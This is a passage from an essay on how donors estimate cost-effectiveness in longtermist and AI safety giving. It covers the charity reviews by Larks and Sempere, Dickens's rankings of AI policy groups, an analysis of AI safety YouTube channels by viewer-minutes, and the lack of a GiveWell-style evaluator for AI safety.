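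The commenter thought the site had adjusted Buhl's figure in the wrong direction. ALLFED hasn't received much money, so it should still have cheap and valuable projects to do, and it now focuses on pilots that cost much less than the one she considered. The objection to the factor of three is fair, but removing that factor would lower the price only to $260 million, still about twice the site's price for AI safety.

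The comment also argues that the old ranking still holds despite changes in the world since 2021. AI safety will receive far more than the $3 billion assumed in the papers, and if returns are logarithmic, doubling that sum halves the value of the next dollar. The war in Ukraine has raised the yearly risk of nuclear war, and AI may raise it further. But people now expect very capable AI sooner, and if it either destroys humanity or makes food disasters easy to survive, preparations for nuclear winter will be useful for fewer years.

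That last change could matter more than the commenter acknowledges. If the preparations stay useful for 5 years instead of the survey model's 20, the benefit falls to a quarter, and the ratio for the 100 millionth dollar drops from 6 to 1.5. Sandberg assumed 75 years, so cutting that to 5 divides his ratios by 15, which puts AI safety ahead for both the 100 millionth dollar and the average dollar. Total funding for AI safety would have to reach about $45 billion to restore his original ratios by spending alone.

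Nobody can run a trial on whether governments would listen, but experiments can reduce the model's uncertainty about food. One of ALLFED's cheaper pilots, for example, grows plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions.

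## Reviews of research organisations by what they publish

Few research organisations have published a model of their own cost-effectiveness, as ALLFED has. Most publish papers, though, and a donor can read those and ask whether they were worth the money. Every year from 2016 to 2021, a writer using the name Larks did this for groups working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) reviewed organisations that aim mainly to improve the distant future, most of which Larks had not covered. He also wanted to see whether numbers would help in evaluating them.

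### How Larks chose where to give

Larks compared his reviews to the work of GiveWell and of a securities analyst. The series began with *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. Each year he reviewed what the organisations had published in the previous twelve months and judged each one's output against its budget to get a rough sense of its average cost-effectiveness. He then compared its reserves with its yearly budget to see how urgently it needed more money.

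Suppose two groups each spend $1 million a year and publish equally good work, but one has $500,000 in reserve and the other has $3 million. Without new donations, the first would run out of money in six months and the second in three years. Larks would have seen this as a reason to favour the first group, but a donor who looked only at the papers would have missed it.

Larks had no formula for combining these judgements. In an early review he wrote that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science", so he weighed each group's productivity against its resources subjectively and donated accordingly. He singled out the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute because it was productive on about a tenth of the budget of the groups he compared it with. He thought MIRI's work was a long shot that would pay off only if its particular view of the situation was correct, but he valued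 it because in that case MIRI was "basically irreplaceable".

Larks had to use judgement to compare the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute with MIRI, because counting papers can't settle which has the stronger case. The case for the Institute is based on cost, and the case for MIRI is based on a small chance of success and a large counterfactual share.

In several years he published his own choice in rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet. Anyone could decode it in seconds, but he wanted readers to come to their own conclusions first. This was sensible because his choice was subjective and could have swayed readers, just as people on the forum may have anchored on one another's prices for a basis point.

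Larks never estimated how much risk any group removed. Trazzi (2025) pointed out this gap in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asking how much a donation to each group would lower the risk of extinction from AI. His example was a $10 million gift that cut the risk up to 2035 by between 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points. That is $1 million to $10 million per basis point, a range that includes Sempere's $5.4 million threshold. Donors can't use Larks's reviews to judge whether a group comes close to that figure.

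Comparing one year's papers with the same year's budget also makes growing groups look wasteful, because they pay new staff at once but may wait a year or two for the resulting papers. The comparison also leaves out findings that a group keeps private because they might help someone build dangerous AI.

Even so, readers valued the reviews. One wrote in *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* that drawing advice for individual donors from a year's research was much harder than summarising it.

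### LessWrong in researcher-years

Sempere worked part-time for between two weeks and a month on all his evaluations together. He warned readers not to rely on them for real decisions. By his own count, an earlier review of 24 grants contained two significant mistakes and half a dozen minor ones, and another had significant errors in at least three of its ten assessments.

Sempere's most complete calculation was for LessWrong, the forum where donors had argued about the Singularity Institute ten years before. He gave no budget for it, but its team page listed about six full-time staff. The case for funding such a site is that it prompts people to do research they would not otherwise do, and brings together people who can work on important problems. LessWrong was attracting about ten new highly active users a year, and Sempere thought those ten probably produced as much as a small or medium-sized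 research institute.

To estimate the research, he counted the votes on posts in 2020, which came to about 40,000. He assumed that a post with 100 votes was worth two weeks of a researcher's time. That makes 800 weeks, which he converted to 200 months, or about 17 researcher-years. He concluded that LessWrong produced substantially more than one researcher-year for each year of staff time.

Sempere gave no range, but he mentioned two reasons to lower the figure. MIRI's employees had written about a quarter of the most popular posts, and many posts might have appeared elsewhere if LessWrong had not existed. The table adjusts for these in turn, then halves the value of a vote. A quarter is only an approximation of the employees' share of all votes, and the last two adjustments are invented.

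| Assumption | Researcher-years in 2020 | Per member of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere's conversion | 17 | 2.8 |
| Without the quarter written by MIRI employees | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| Half of the rest would have appeared elsewhere | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 votes are worth one week instead of two | 3.1 | 0.5 |

Sempere's later figures for the AI safety community can be used to convert this into a cost per basis point of risk removed. At his midpoints, the community removed 14 basis points in about 8,000 person-years. If LessWrong's researcher-years were as useful as the average, 17 of them would remove 0.03 basis points. Six staff at his midpoint of $102,000 each cost about $610,000, which gives about $20 million per basis point. Using the last row of the table instead gives about $110 million. The enormous uncertainty about how much risk the community has removed also applies to both figures.

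The bigger problem is that votes depend on how many people read the posts, not only on the research in them. If LessWrong's readership doubled, the same posts might collect twice as many votes, and the estimate would rise to 33 researcher-years without any new research. Sempere used the figures only to check his intuition, and they aren't reliable enough for much more than that.

Votes also don't measure some of the site's effects. The commenter steve2152 wrote that he had no idea how he would have got into AI safety without LessWrong. He had a full-time job, young children and no obviously relevant credentials when he started posting there in 2019, and by 2021 he was working on AI safety full-time.

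### Verdicts without a common unit

Sempere had hoped to give every organisation a very wide range on a single scale. Suppose one produces between 1 and 1,000,000 units of good per dollar and another between 0.01 and 1,000. The ranges overlap, but a donor should still choose the first, because its geometric midpoint is about 300 times higher.

He never found a suitable unit. He considered "quality-adjusted research projects", but a good project in one field may do far more than an equally good one in another. He also considered the "microtopia", a millionth of the value of an ideal future. This covers everything, but nobody can measure it. He therefore gave separate verdicts and no ranking.

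| Organisation | What Sempere found | His view |
|---|---|---|
| All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, UK | About $40,000 spent in 2020; 75 parliamentarians; no change yet in government policy | Promising and very cheap |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), US | Many reports and testimonies; $63 million from Open Philanthropy | Probably valuable, partly because Open Philanthropy kept funding it |
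| Future of Life Institute | Core team of nine, five with other affiliations | Uncertain |
| Rethink Priorities, long-term work only | Two researchers, one of them part-time | Too small to judge |
| Simon Institute for Long-Term Governance | A new organisation | Worth funding for two years to see how it does |
| 80,000 Hours | About $3 million and 19 staff | Valuable, but uncertain whether it should expand |
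| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1.83 million and 13.7 staff planned for 2021 | Unsure how to judge it; not keen on its research plans |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Several separate teams and no annual review of the whole | High opinion, based mostly on reputation |
| Global Priorities Institute | Philosophy papers and a growing economics programme | Uncertain how the work leads to impact |

His verdicts on CSET and the Future of Humanity Institute relied largely on what funders or other researchers already thought, so they are little help to a donor who wants to check those opinions.

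Commenters on a draft found the Center on Long-Term Risk's budget surprisingly large and compared it with that of 80,000 Hours. But the Center spends less per member of staff, at about $134,000 compared with about $158,000. What each person achieves is much less certain than what they cost. 80,000 Hours tracked how many people changed careers because of its advice, but said in its own review that these changes probably captured only a minority of its value. An evaluator might try to estimate the total value by scaling up from the part that 80,000 Hours can measure. If that part is worth 10 units and makes up between 5% and 50% of the total, the total is anywhere from 20 to 200. Sempere had found that this method leads to large errors.

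Some of the people Sempere had written about, or their associates, replied in the comments. Michael Aird, who had spent three months at the Center on Long-Term Risk, disputed Sempere's impression that it was fairly disconnected from similar groups, and named several people who had worked both there and elsewhere. He thought its research was useful even to donors who didn't share its special concern for preventing suffering. Another former fellow said the fellowship was probably their best career decision. Ozzie Gooen, who had worked with Sempere on the project, valued these accounts but suspected that people with bad experiences would be less willing to post.

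Other replies showed how hard it is to count an organisation's staff from outside. David Manheim, a contractor for the Future of Humanity Institute's biosecurity team, said the team was larger than its web page suggested, because it also worked with summer fellows, doctoral students and people employed elsewhere. Linch, who had asked the forum what a basis point was worth, worked at Rethink Priorities and supplied its figures. Its long-term research team would use about 1.9 years of employees' time in 2021, or about 3 years if interns and a volunteer were included. With the same number of papers, the team would look almost 60% more productive per person by the narrower count. The internships were meant more for training than for producing research, so even an exact count of papers would not measure how well they served their main purpose.

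### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Sempere was harshest on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which Huw Price, Jaan Tallinn and Martin Rees founded in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. After skimming its researchers' past work, he judged that about 5 were working on things he considered valuable and about 14 were "unaligned or unproductive". He was uncertain about another 4. CSER also had 6 support staff.

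If all 29 people cost the same, a general donation to CSER would pay nearly six salaries for each of the five researchers Sempere rated highly, or a little over three if the uncertain four were also good. A donor who could direct a gift to one of the five would pay roughly one salary. The classification is therefore more useful for judging unrestricted donations to CSER than for judging its best projects.

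However, this assessment depends on one person's quick reading. Sempere labelled it an "unmitigated inside view", and readers of the draft called it "almost unfairly subjective". He later explained that CSER's leaders presumably thought its work valuable and probably knew more about it than he did, so he should perhaps have averaged their opinion with his own. Nobody from CSER answered in the comments. Sempere also evaluated CSER for SoGive, the charity evaluator that commissioned his funding thresholds, and in 2025 he linked to that work when Trazzi asked for cost-effectiveness analyses.

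In its *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report*, CSER lists workshops, public lectures, and engagement with governments and industry alongside its publications. A reviewer who reads only the research will miss a centre whose main effect comes from advising officials. But a meeting with an official, like a paper, is an intermediate output, and it is usually harder for an outsider to judge.

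### Whether more papers mean less risk

Both reviewers assumed that good research lowers risk, but neither tested this. Some research may go unused. The Center on Long-Term Risk had studied how to keep malevolent people out of power. Sempere found the original post interesting but thought that proposals such as psychopathy tests for politicians were unrealistic. He conceded that they might become possible after a scandal like Watergate, if someone had them ready, so the value of this research may depend on a political crisis that the researchers can't predict. A commenter suggested publishing politicians' test results instead of barring anyone who failed.

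Sempere found CSET's testimony to Congress thoughtful and well suited to its audience, but he couldn't tell whether it had affected policy. Research can also have an effect for reasons unrelated to its content. He suggested that the UK Parliament might listen to an Oxford professor on future generations because of the professorship, whatever the professor's field. If so, the Global Priorities Institute's papers could have an effect by helping its staff get good posts, and a reviewer who judged only the arguments would misjudge the papers' effect.

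Other research duplicates work already under way. The Center on Long-Term Risk planned to study how several AI systems learn to interact with one another, but according to an earlier post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, this topic was not especially neglected. An excellent paper on it might change little, as with the researcher Alice and her ten rival teams.

The most serious possibility is that an organisation's work does harm. When Open Philanthropy gave CSET its first grant, it worried that drawing attention to AI and security might bring regulation too early. Sempere thought CSET had mostly communicated carefully, but noted that some of its research treated AI as a race between the United States and China. The Future of Life Institute's film about autonomous weapons got a million views on YouTube, but Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, said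 that many important people in international security had received it poorly and that its makers then found it harder to reach them. If he was right, the view count was a poor measure of the film's effect on the people it most needed to persuade.

Technical alignment research has a related risk, because methods that make AI systems more obedient also make them easier to sell. A better paper on such a method could therefore both reduce accidents and speed up development.

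A hypothetical comparison shows how much these problems can matter. Two groups have the same budget, and a useful paper does as much good as a harmful one does damage.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 20 | 5 |
| Chance that anyone acts on a paper | 10% | 30% |
| Share that nobody else would have written | 30% | 80% |
| Chance of good minus chance of harm | 60% | 80% |
| Expected net useful papers | 0.36 | 0.96 |

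Group B publishes a quarter as many papers but does almost three times as much good. Counting papers works better when two groups study the same problem for the same readers, because the other factors are then likely to be similar. It can also identify a group that publishes nothing and has no good reason not to publish. Sempere's later list of methods includes this as a sanity check.

### The organisations and the reviews after 2021

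Judging organisations by their research can also miss operational problems, as it did with the Future of Humanity Institute. Larks had reviewed some of its output favourably, and Sempere thought highly of it. But Oxford had already frozen its hiring and fundraising, and the institute later closed. Sempere had asked whether its operations would become a serious bottleneck, but he had no answer and couldn't have found one in its papers. He had also recommended judging its teams separately. One of those he admired most, the Centre for the Governance of AI, left Oxford in 2021 and so survived the institute's closure.

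CSER, which Sempere had rated far lower, has since found a major donor. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* describes a "transformative gift" from Carl Feinberg, who made his fortune in software. The gift changes what a small donor could add, though it doesn't show that Sempere was wrong about CSER's research.

Larks's review of 2021 was his last. He gave his reasons in a comment on Eevee's *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (2023). The reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work", and he never knew how many people they helped. They received many votes on the forum, but so did posts that took much less effort. Another member offered to pay for reviews of 2022 and 2023.

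Other writers have continued Larks's surveys of the research, but not his comparison of charities. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* lists research groups with their aims and staff numbers, and names his series among its predecessors. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* also covers the field but, "unlike the late Larks reviews", is not mainly meant to direct donations. It refers prospective donors to MATS or to funds that choose projects for them.

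Sempere's set of evaluations has no direct successor either. Gooen had hoped that other people would take over most of this work, perhaps in one or two small organisations independent of the large ones. In September 2025 a researcher answering Trazzi's question knew of no comparable effort apart from Sempere's 2021 models. Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, was considering a similar effort at the time. By April 2026 it had published one analysis, of YouTube channels about AI safety, and was not preparing any others.

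## Comparing AI policy groups and video channels

Larks and Sempere had judged organisations mainly by their research. In 2024 Michael Dickens, a donor who wanted to support AI policy, found that both sets of reviews were out of date and that most funds focused on technical work, so he listed every AI policy group he could find and reviewed 28 organisations, spending an hour or two on each.

### How Dickens reached AI policy

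Dickens had worried about existential risk for more than a decade but had never donated directly to reduce it. He thinks animals today suffer far more in total than humans do, and he disliked how people who talked about extinction ignored them. In 2024 he decided that this dislike had been influencing his donations. He estimated a 65% chance that, at current funding levels, existential risk work is more cost-effective than work to help animals in the distant future, because a friendly AI would probably treat animals well.

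He chose AI from among the existential risks. He was 95% confident that it was more likely than engineered pandemics to cause extinction, and 85% confident that it was more likely than nuclear war to do so.

He then had to choose between technical research and policy. He reasoned that a research donation, like a vote that counts only if it breaks a tie, would matter only if total spending on alignment ended up close to the cost of a solution. His median guesses were $100 billion for that cost and $1 billion for the field's spending. But he was so unsure of both numbers that their ranges overlapped, which left a donation some chance of making the difference.

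Dickens's rough model made policy about three times as cost-effective as research. More pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000, while assuming a nearly even chance of solving alignment without government help made research more cost-effective. Dickens said that he had chosen policy first and would have changed the model if its result had contradicted that choice. The model is useful for seeing which beliefs his choice depends on, but it isn't independent evidence for it. It also treats alignment as all or nothing. If partial progress lowers risk too, research does some good even when spending falls far short of what a full solution requires, and policy's lead shrinks.

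Within policy, he preferred advocacy to policy research because he thought going from no regulation to mediocre regulation mattered more than going from mediocre to good. He was 85% confident that slowing AI down was better than advancing AI and safety research together, and 80% confident that donors should back groups that oppose the AI companies over groups that cooperate with them. If these two judgments and his 80% confidence in policy over research are independent, there is a 54% chance that he is right about all three. They probably aren't independent, but another donor could share his general outlook and still end up with a very different list.

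### The tiers

Dickens looked for groups that tried to persuade policymakers, prioritized extinction risk over lesser AI problems, worked on United States policy and needed money. Only PauseAI US, the Center for AI Policy and Palisade Research met all four conditions. He stopped investigating a group as soon as he found a reason not to fund it.

| His verdict | Organisation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
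| Top five | AI Safety and Governance Fund | Cheap tests of which messages about AI risk persuade people |
| Top five | PauseAI US | Protests and lobbying for a pause, which large funders avoid |
| Top five | Center for AI Policy | Concrete draft legislation, and well short of its $1.6 million target for 2025 |
| Good but not short of money | Future of Life Institute | Useful advocacy, but a $400 million endowment |
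| Would fund with more money | Lightcone Infrastructure | Makes many kinds of AI safety work slightly better |
| Would not fund | Center for Long-Term Resilience | Reports too vague to act on |
| Would not fund | CSET | Ample money, and research mostly unrelated to extinction |

Palisade and MIRI completed the top five. MIRI had turned from technical research to campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development.

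He illustrated Lightcone's position with invented numbers. If Lightcone makes each of ten kinds of safety work 20% better, and each kind is worth 1 point, a donation to it is worth 2 points. He gave well-chosen policy work 5 points. Lightcone would score higher if it made each kind more than 50% better, but nobody has measured how much it improves them.

Dickens relied heavily on published documents, as the two think tanks he rejected show. He praised the Center for AI Policy's draft law for being specific. Under it, buyers of advanced chips costing $30,000 would fill in a one-page form, the most capable AI systems would need permits, and the government could shut down a system that was going out of control. By contrast, the Center for Long-Term Resilience had advised the British government to reduce inefficiency and give regulators enough expertise, which nobody would oppose. Dickens inferred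 that a group with weak public reports probably does weak work in private.

CSET impressed Sempere in 2021, partly because Open Philanthropy kept funding it. Dickens, however, counted that funding against CSET. He thought that Open Philanthropy had poor judgement on AI policy and that it preferred groups that played down extinction risk, so as a rule of thumb he avoided anything it funded.

He ranked the AI Safety and Governance Fund first, but planned to give it $5,000 and PauseAI US $30,000. The fund was so small that he didn't want to supply too much of its budget, and he expected it to drop quickly in his ranking once it had more money. He had already given $5,000 to PauseAI Global, a sister organisation of PauseAI US, before he finished the review.

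### What commenters found wrong

Several readers objected that much policy work happens in private. One argued that Dickens should have sent his notes to the groups before publishing. He answered that contacting 28 organisations would take too long, talking to them would make him too polite, and they could reply afterwards. Larks said he had used a template and a spreadsheet to contact organisations and found it quick. But he agreed about the politeness, and remembered removing one organisation entirely after it complained.

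The mistakes in the review are a reason to check its claims. Dickens had written that MIRI didn't plan to target policymakers, but someone from MIRI replied that they had just spent a week in Washington meeting policymakers. He corrected the review and thought somewhat better of MIRI, but kept it in fifth place. He had also written that the Centre for the Governance of AI did more technical research than policy work, then conceded that this was probably wrong. Neither mistake changed where he donated, but either might have mattered to a reader with different priorities.

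Another reader called it bizarre to treat Open Philanthropy's support as a reason against a charity. Dickens replied that he took it as weak to moderate evidence that hardly mattered once he had looked at what a group did. Someone who had investigated a grant for Open Philanthropy then mentioned that it had recently recommended a grant to Palisade, Dickens's fourth choice.

Dickens argued against working from inside by listing people who joined AI companies or sought influence and failed to make anything safer. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that Dickens should also count the successes, such as Abraham Lincoln, who ended slavery by gaining power in a government that had enforced it. This was a good objection, because listing only failures can make any strategy look hopeless. Dickens said it had made him less certain.

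### The second review

In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens kept the same priorities but was more pessimistic about the options. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50% and wrote that no plan looked feasible, including the one he preferred. That plan was a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe, and he preferred it only because he thought the alternatives were worse.

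He had meanwhile written a report on AI safety policy for Rethink Priorities, published in September 2025. He reviewed many types of work and picked out four: talking to policymakers about extinction, writing legislation, training AI models to be kinder to animals, and planning for animal welfare after very capable AI arrives. He had changed his mind about the last two, reasoning that if there is a 20% chance that an AI aligned with humans would still be bad for animals, and work on that problem receives far less than 20% as much money as AI safety, the next dollar might do more good there. He still gave to existential risk work, because the advocacy groups he liked were just as short of money and a pause would also allow more time to help animals.

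Dickens had also grown more confident in protests. Some studies of protests make use of the fact that rain falls more or less at random, comparing places where it stopped a protest with places where the protest went ahead in dry weather. He found the evidence better than he had expected, but the strongest studies covered nationwide movements, and PauseAI's protests are small. They had gained no traction in a year, which he took as weak evidence against them. He thinks most of their expected value comes from a small chance that they grow enormously, perhaps after an AI accident.

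PauseAI US also organised letters to Congress, including a campaign against a ten-year ban on AI regulation. Dickens thought this might be its most important work and knew of nobody else doing it. He planned to give the group $40,000 and noted that no grantmaker supported it. The lack of grants makes his donation more likely to matter, but it could also mean that grantmakers saw a problem he missed.

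Four of the 2024 finalists were still active when he wrote. He had already given the AI Safety and Governance Fund $10,000, twice what he had planned, but was less sure about its next project. He didn't discuss the Center for AI Policy, and he didn't explain why.

The reviews influenced at least one other donor, who commented that 70% of the nearly $30,000 they gave over the past year went to AI policy groups, mainly Palisade. The donor couldn't say where the money would have gone otherwise.

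Dickens never estimated a cost per basis point, but Sempere's thresholds show what Dickens's $40,000 donation would have to achieve. Suppose a global halt would lower existential risk by ten percentage points. At $5.4 million per basis point, the donation would need to raise the chance of a halt by about 1 in 135,000. At $3 billion per basis point, which Sempere would refuse to pay, 1 in 75 million would be enough. Dickens's evidence about protests can't distinguish between those two chances.

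### Counting minutes of attention

Dickens skipped video projects in 2025 because he didn't know how to evaluate them, and referred readers to an analysis of them, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, 2025). Abramovitch and Chen described their work as an early step towards a GiveWell for AI safety. They began with videos because anyone can watch them and YouTube publishes the view counts. Chen also explained, in Manifund's edition of the analysis, that AI safety videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that he wanted better estimates of what they achieved.

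Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

*adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment*

Dividing by the cost gives adjusted minutes per dollar. When a creator didn't supply figures, the authors assumed the average viewer watched 33% of a video. They priced unpaid work at what the creator could have earned elsewhere, and subtracted advertising and sponsor income.

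The last three factors are weights. The audience weight is 1 for average people worldwide. It rises if viewers are influential or likely to change career, and could reach a billion if the only viewer were the US president. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, with the average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber, set at 1. Alignment, from −1 to 1, measures how close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants to spread. An evaluator who mainly wants people to change careers might give a video about pausing AI 0.5, whereas Dickens would presumably give it close to 1.

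In the comments, Dickens recalculated the ranking using views instead of minutes. The table gives his views per dollar, along with approximate minutes per dollar calculated from the ratios he posted. Both use the original data, before any quality weights.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context, by 80,000 Hours | 36 | 340 |
| AI Species | 35 | 330 |
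| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 230 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 160 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 130 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 56 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 32 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 28 |
| Michaël Trazzi on TikTok | 217 | 18 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 18 |

The best channel gets about 19 times as many minutes per dollar as the worst. For comparison, a dollar would buy an estimated 8 minutes of YouTube advertising, or pay someone the world's average wage to watch videos for 10 minutes. Rational Animations scores low because it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined.

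Subtracting income from costs overstates the cost-effectiveness of successful channels. Cognitive Revolution cost $750,000 and earned $500,000, so the authors divided its minutes by $250,000. If it had earned $700,000 with the same audience, it would have looked five times as cost-effective. A channel that broke even would have looked infinitely cost-effective, even though it wouldn't need donations. The authors acknowledged that their figures were averages, not estimates of what an additional donation would achieve.

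### Robert Miles's figure by hand

Abramovitch estimated that people had watched Miles's videos for 31.6 million minutes and that the videos had cost $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years. This works out to 31.6 minutes per dollar. Miles's audience scored 12, and his total weight was also 12, which gives about 380 adjusted minutes per dollar (31.6 × 12).

Miles then supplied corrections. His channel's records showed 46.4 million minutes, and he estimated a further 97.3 million for videos he had made for the channel Computerphile. He also believed he had received only about $300,000 in grants.

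| Minutes counted | Cost | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million | $1 million | 380 |
| 46.4 million | $1 million | 560 |
| 143.7 million, with Computerphile | $1 million | 1,720 |
| 143.7 million, with Computerphile | $300,000 | 5,750 |

The figure rises fifteenfold without any change to the weights. The top row leaves out most of Miles's audience, but the bottom row is too high because it leaves out Computerphile's costs and the years he worked without a grant. Chen defended the $1 million as an attempt to include the pay Miles had given up, but some of the grant money had gone to projects other than videos.

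### The argument over the weights

Trazzi, who had asked whether AI safety had a GiveWell, was also one of the creators under review. He said the review undercounted his TikTok minutes by a factor of ten and put the cost of his work at $24,000, when he had done only $8,000 worth under his grant. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 to 389. (He called these quality-adjusted minutes, but they match the unadjusted column above.) Abramovitch instead raised the cost to $26,000, because Trazzi had worked for 13 weeks and valued his time at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch was right to count unpaid weeks, since a creator could otherwise look cheap by waiting to ask for a salary, but that doesn't settle the dispute about the minutes.

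They disagreed even more about quality. In the original analysis, Trazzi's TikTok videos had a weight of 0.1 and his YouTube channel, The Inside View, had 0.2. Trazzi pointed out that his second most popular YouTube video was an interview with Miles, whose own channel had a weight 60 times higher. He proposed 2.7 for YouTube. For TikTok he first suggested 2, then lowered this to 1 after Neel Nanda, another commenter, doubted that people scrolling through short clips absorbed much. On the original data, Miles and Trazzi's TikTok account differ by less than a factor of two in minutes per dollar. With the original weights applied, Miles leads by a factor of about 210, while Trazzi leads by 31 to 1 in views per dollar.

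Abramovitch defended Miles's high weight by saying he had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers and everyone had mentioned Miles first. Three told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Trazzi thought Miles came to mind mainly because he had started earliest. A survey of people already interested in AI safety can show who influenced them, but not how many other viewers watched Miles and did nothing.

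Measuring videos by minutes watched also strongly affects which ones rank highest. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, but the formula counts 20% more minutes for the hour-long video. Abramovitch doubted that anyone had ever acted on a one-minute video. Drew Spartz, who makes AI Species, offered some evidence for Abramovitch's view. He said short videos earn 10 to 100 times less per view from advertisers and sponsors, who have a reason to care whether viewers act. Buying a product is very different from changing career, but this evidence doesn't depend on an evaluator's taste.

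Abramovitch and Chen said that their analysis shouldn't cause large shifts in funding. Mox nevertheless cites an average of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to argue for a paid fellowship for twenty new video makers. That average comes from established channels, and most beginners will probably do worse.

### From minutes to basis points

A commenter compared counting adjusted minutes to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Trials have measured how nets affect malaria cases, but an evaluator has to guess the effect of videos, and that guess depends on what viewers are supposed to do.

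Suppose the videos are meant to recruit AI safety researchers. At Sempere's midpoint estimates, 1,730 people reduced risk by 14 basis points, or about 0.008 each. If Miles's videos recruited only the three people who told Abramovitch so, his $1 million bought a reduction of 0.024 basis points, at about $41 million per basis point. If those three were a fair sample of the community, with 3 recruits among every 50 people, he recruited about 100 and the price falls to $1.2 million. Both prices assume that none of the recruits would have found the field without him. They also exclude the recruits' salaries, which would add about $57 million per basis point in either case. Videos can therefore look inexpensive to a donor who expects others to pay the researchers, but still cost more in total than hiring researchers directly.

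Viewers might instead put pressure on politicians. Trazzi reported that a Siliconversations video with 80,000 views led to 2,000 emails to elected representatives, or one email for every 40 views (2.5%). That whole video was about sending emails. A video on the much larger Rational Animations channel, made with the campaign group ControlAI, led to far fewer emails, so the political value of a minute of viewing varies between videos. The next table shows the steps from $1 million of video spending to a law. The figure of 120 viewing minutes per dollar comes from Mox, the 2.5% comes from the Siliconversations video, and the other inputs are invented.

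| Step | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views, at 8 minutes each | 15 million | 15 million | 15 million |
| Share of views that lead to an email | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Rise in the chance of a strong law per 100,000 emails | 0.01 points | 0.1 points | 1 point |
| Cut in existential risk if it passes | 1 basis point | 10 basis points | 100 basis points |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 20% | 50% | 80% |
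| Cost per basis point | $333 billion | $267 million | $333,000 |

The highest price is a million times the lowest, and both of Sempere's thresholds fall between them. Replacing 120 minutes per dollar with the best or worst channel's figure would change each price by less than a factor of seven. Most of the uncertainty comes from what happens after the viewer closes the video, and the table doesn't account for the possibility that a campaign backfires.

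Some of those steps are measurable. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in the press, said that 22% of people in the group's surveys changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk after seeing its material, and that the change lasted. Video makers could run similar surveys and count the emails their viewers send. But surveying viewers can't show how much 100,000 emails change the chance that a law passes, or how much the law would lower the risk. Dickens had to judge both when he chose PauseAI US, and did so without writing down a number for either.

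## Leaving the choice to a fund, and checking the fund

Dickens spent an hour or two on each organisation, and most donors won't spend that long. People who give to global health can follow GiveWell instead. In September 2025 Trazzi asked the Effective Altruism Forum whether AI safety had an equivalent, and Dickens said it didn't.

### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

Dickens thought nobody could estimate a charity's effect on extinction risk with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He thought people could make rough estimates, but they would have to make up many of the inputs, readers would dispute those inputs, and different ones would change the answer radically. He still wanted people to publish more rough estimates, and as an example he linked to his own model of AnimalHarmBench, a project meant to improve how AI systems treat animals. Because he had shared the model, someone who knew the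 project was able to tell him about two hours later that it had cost around $30,000, a tenth of what he had assumed.

Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had worked at GiveWell, added that AI changes too fast. A line of research can go out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. By contrast, she understood that one of the studies GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication. She also suspected that few small and mid-sized donors would act on the estimates, so publishing them would move little money.

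Chen, of Manifund, pointed to the social difficulty of criticising colleagues in public. AI safety is a small field in which opinions travel by word of mouth, so a reviewer needs thick skin. Large funders have little reason to publish their analyses, since they will have money to give either way and publishing exposes them to criticism.

The incentives probably explain more than the uncertainty does. Large funders face the same slow feedback and disputed assumptions, but they still have to choose what to fund. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, uses cost-effectiveness estimates to make those choices. Some of the numbers Trazzi wanted may therefore exist in private documents.

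Neel Nanda thought any estimate that ignored the field's basic disagreements would fail. He suggested that evaluators state a worldview and estimate what an extra $1 million would do if it were true. These invented figures show how a donor could use such estimates.

| Basis points removed by $1 million | If research can make AI safe in time | If only a halt can |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 0.05 | 0.005 |
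| A campaign for a halt | 0.01 | 0.04 |

A donor who thinks the two worldviews equally likely should expect 0.0275 basis points from research and 0.025 from the campaign. If the donor gives the second worldview a 60% probability, the campaign is better, with 0.028 against 0.023 for research. The evaluator doesn't have to settle the argument about AI, because the donor supplies that probability. But the evaluator still has to guess the four numbers in the table, which is no easier than before.

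Nobody seems to have done this on any scale. Apart from Manifund's analysis of video channels, the main new effort is grantmaking.ai, which was interested in April 2026 in finding people who could produce such analyses in bulk, and had launched a website by August. The larger new ventures of 2026 distribute money, and donors have to trust the people who choose the grants.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

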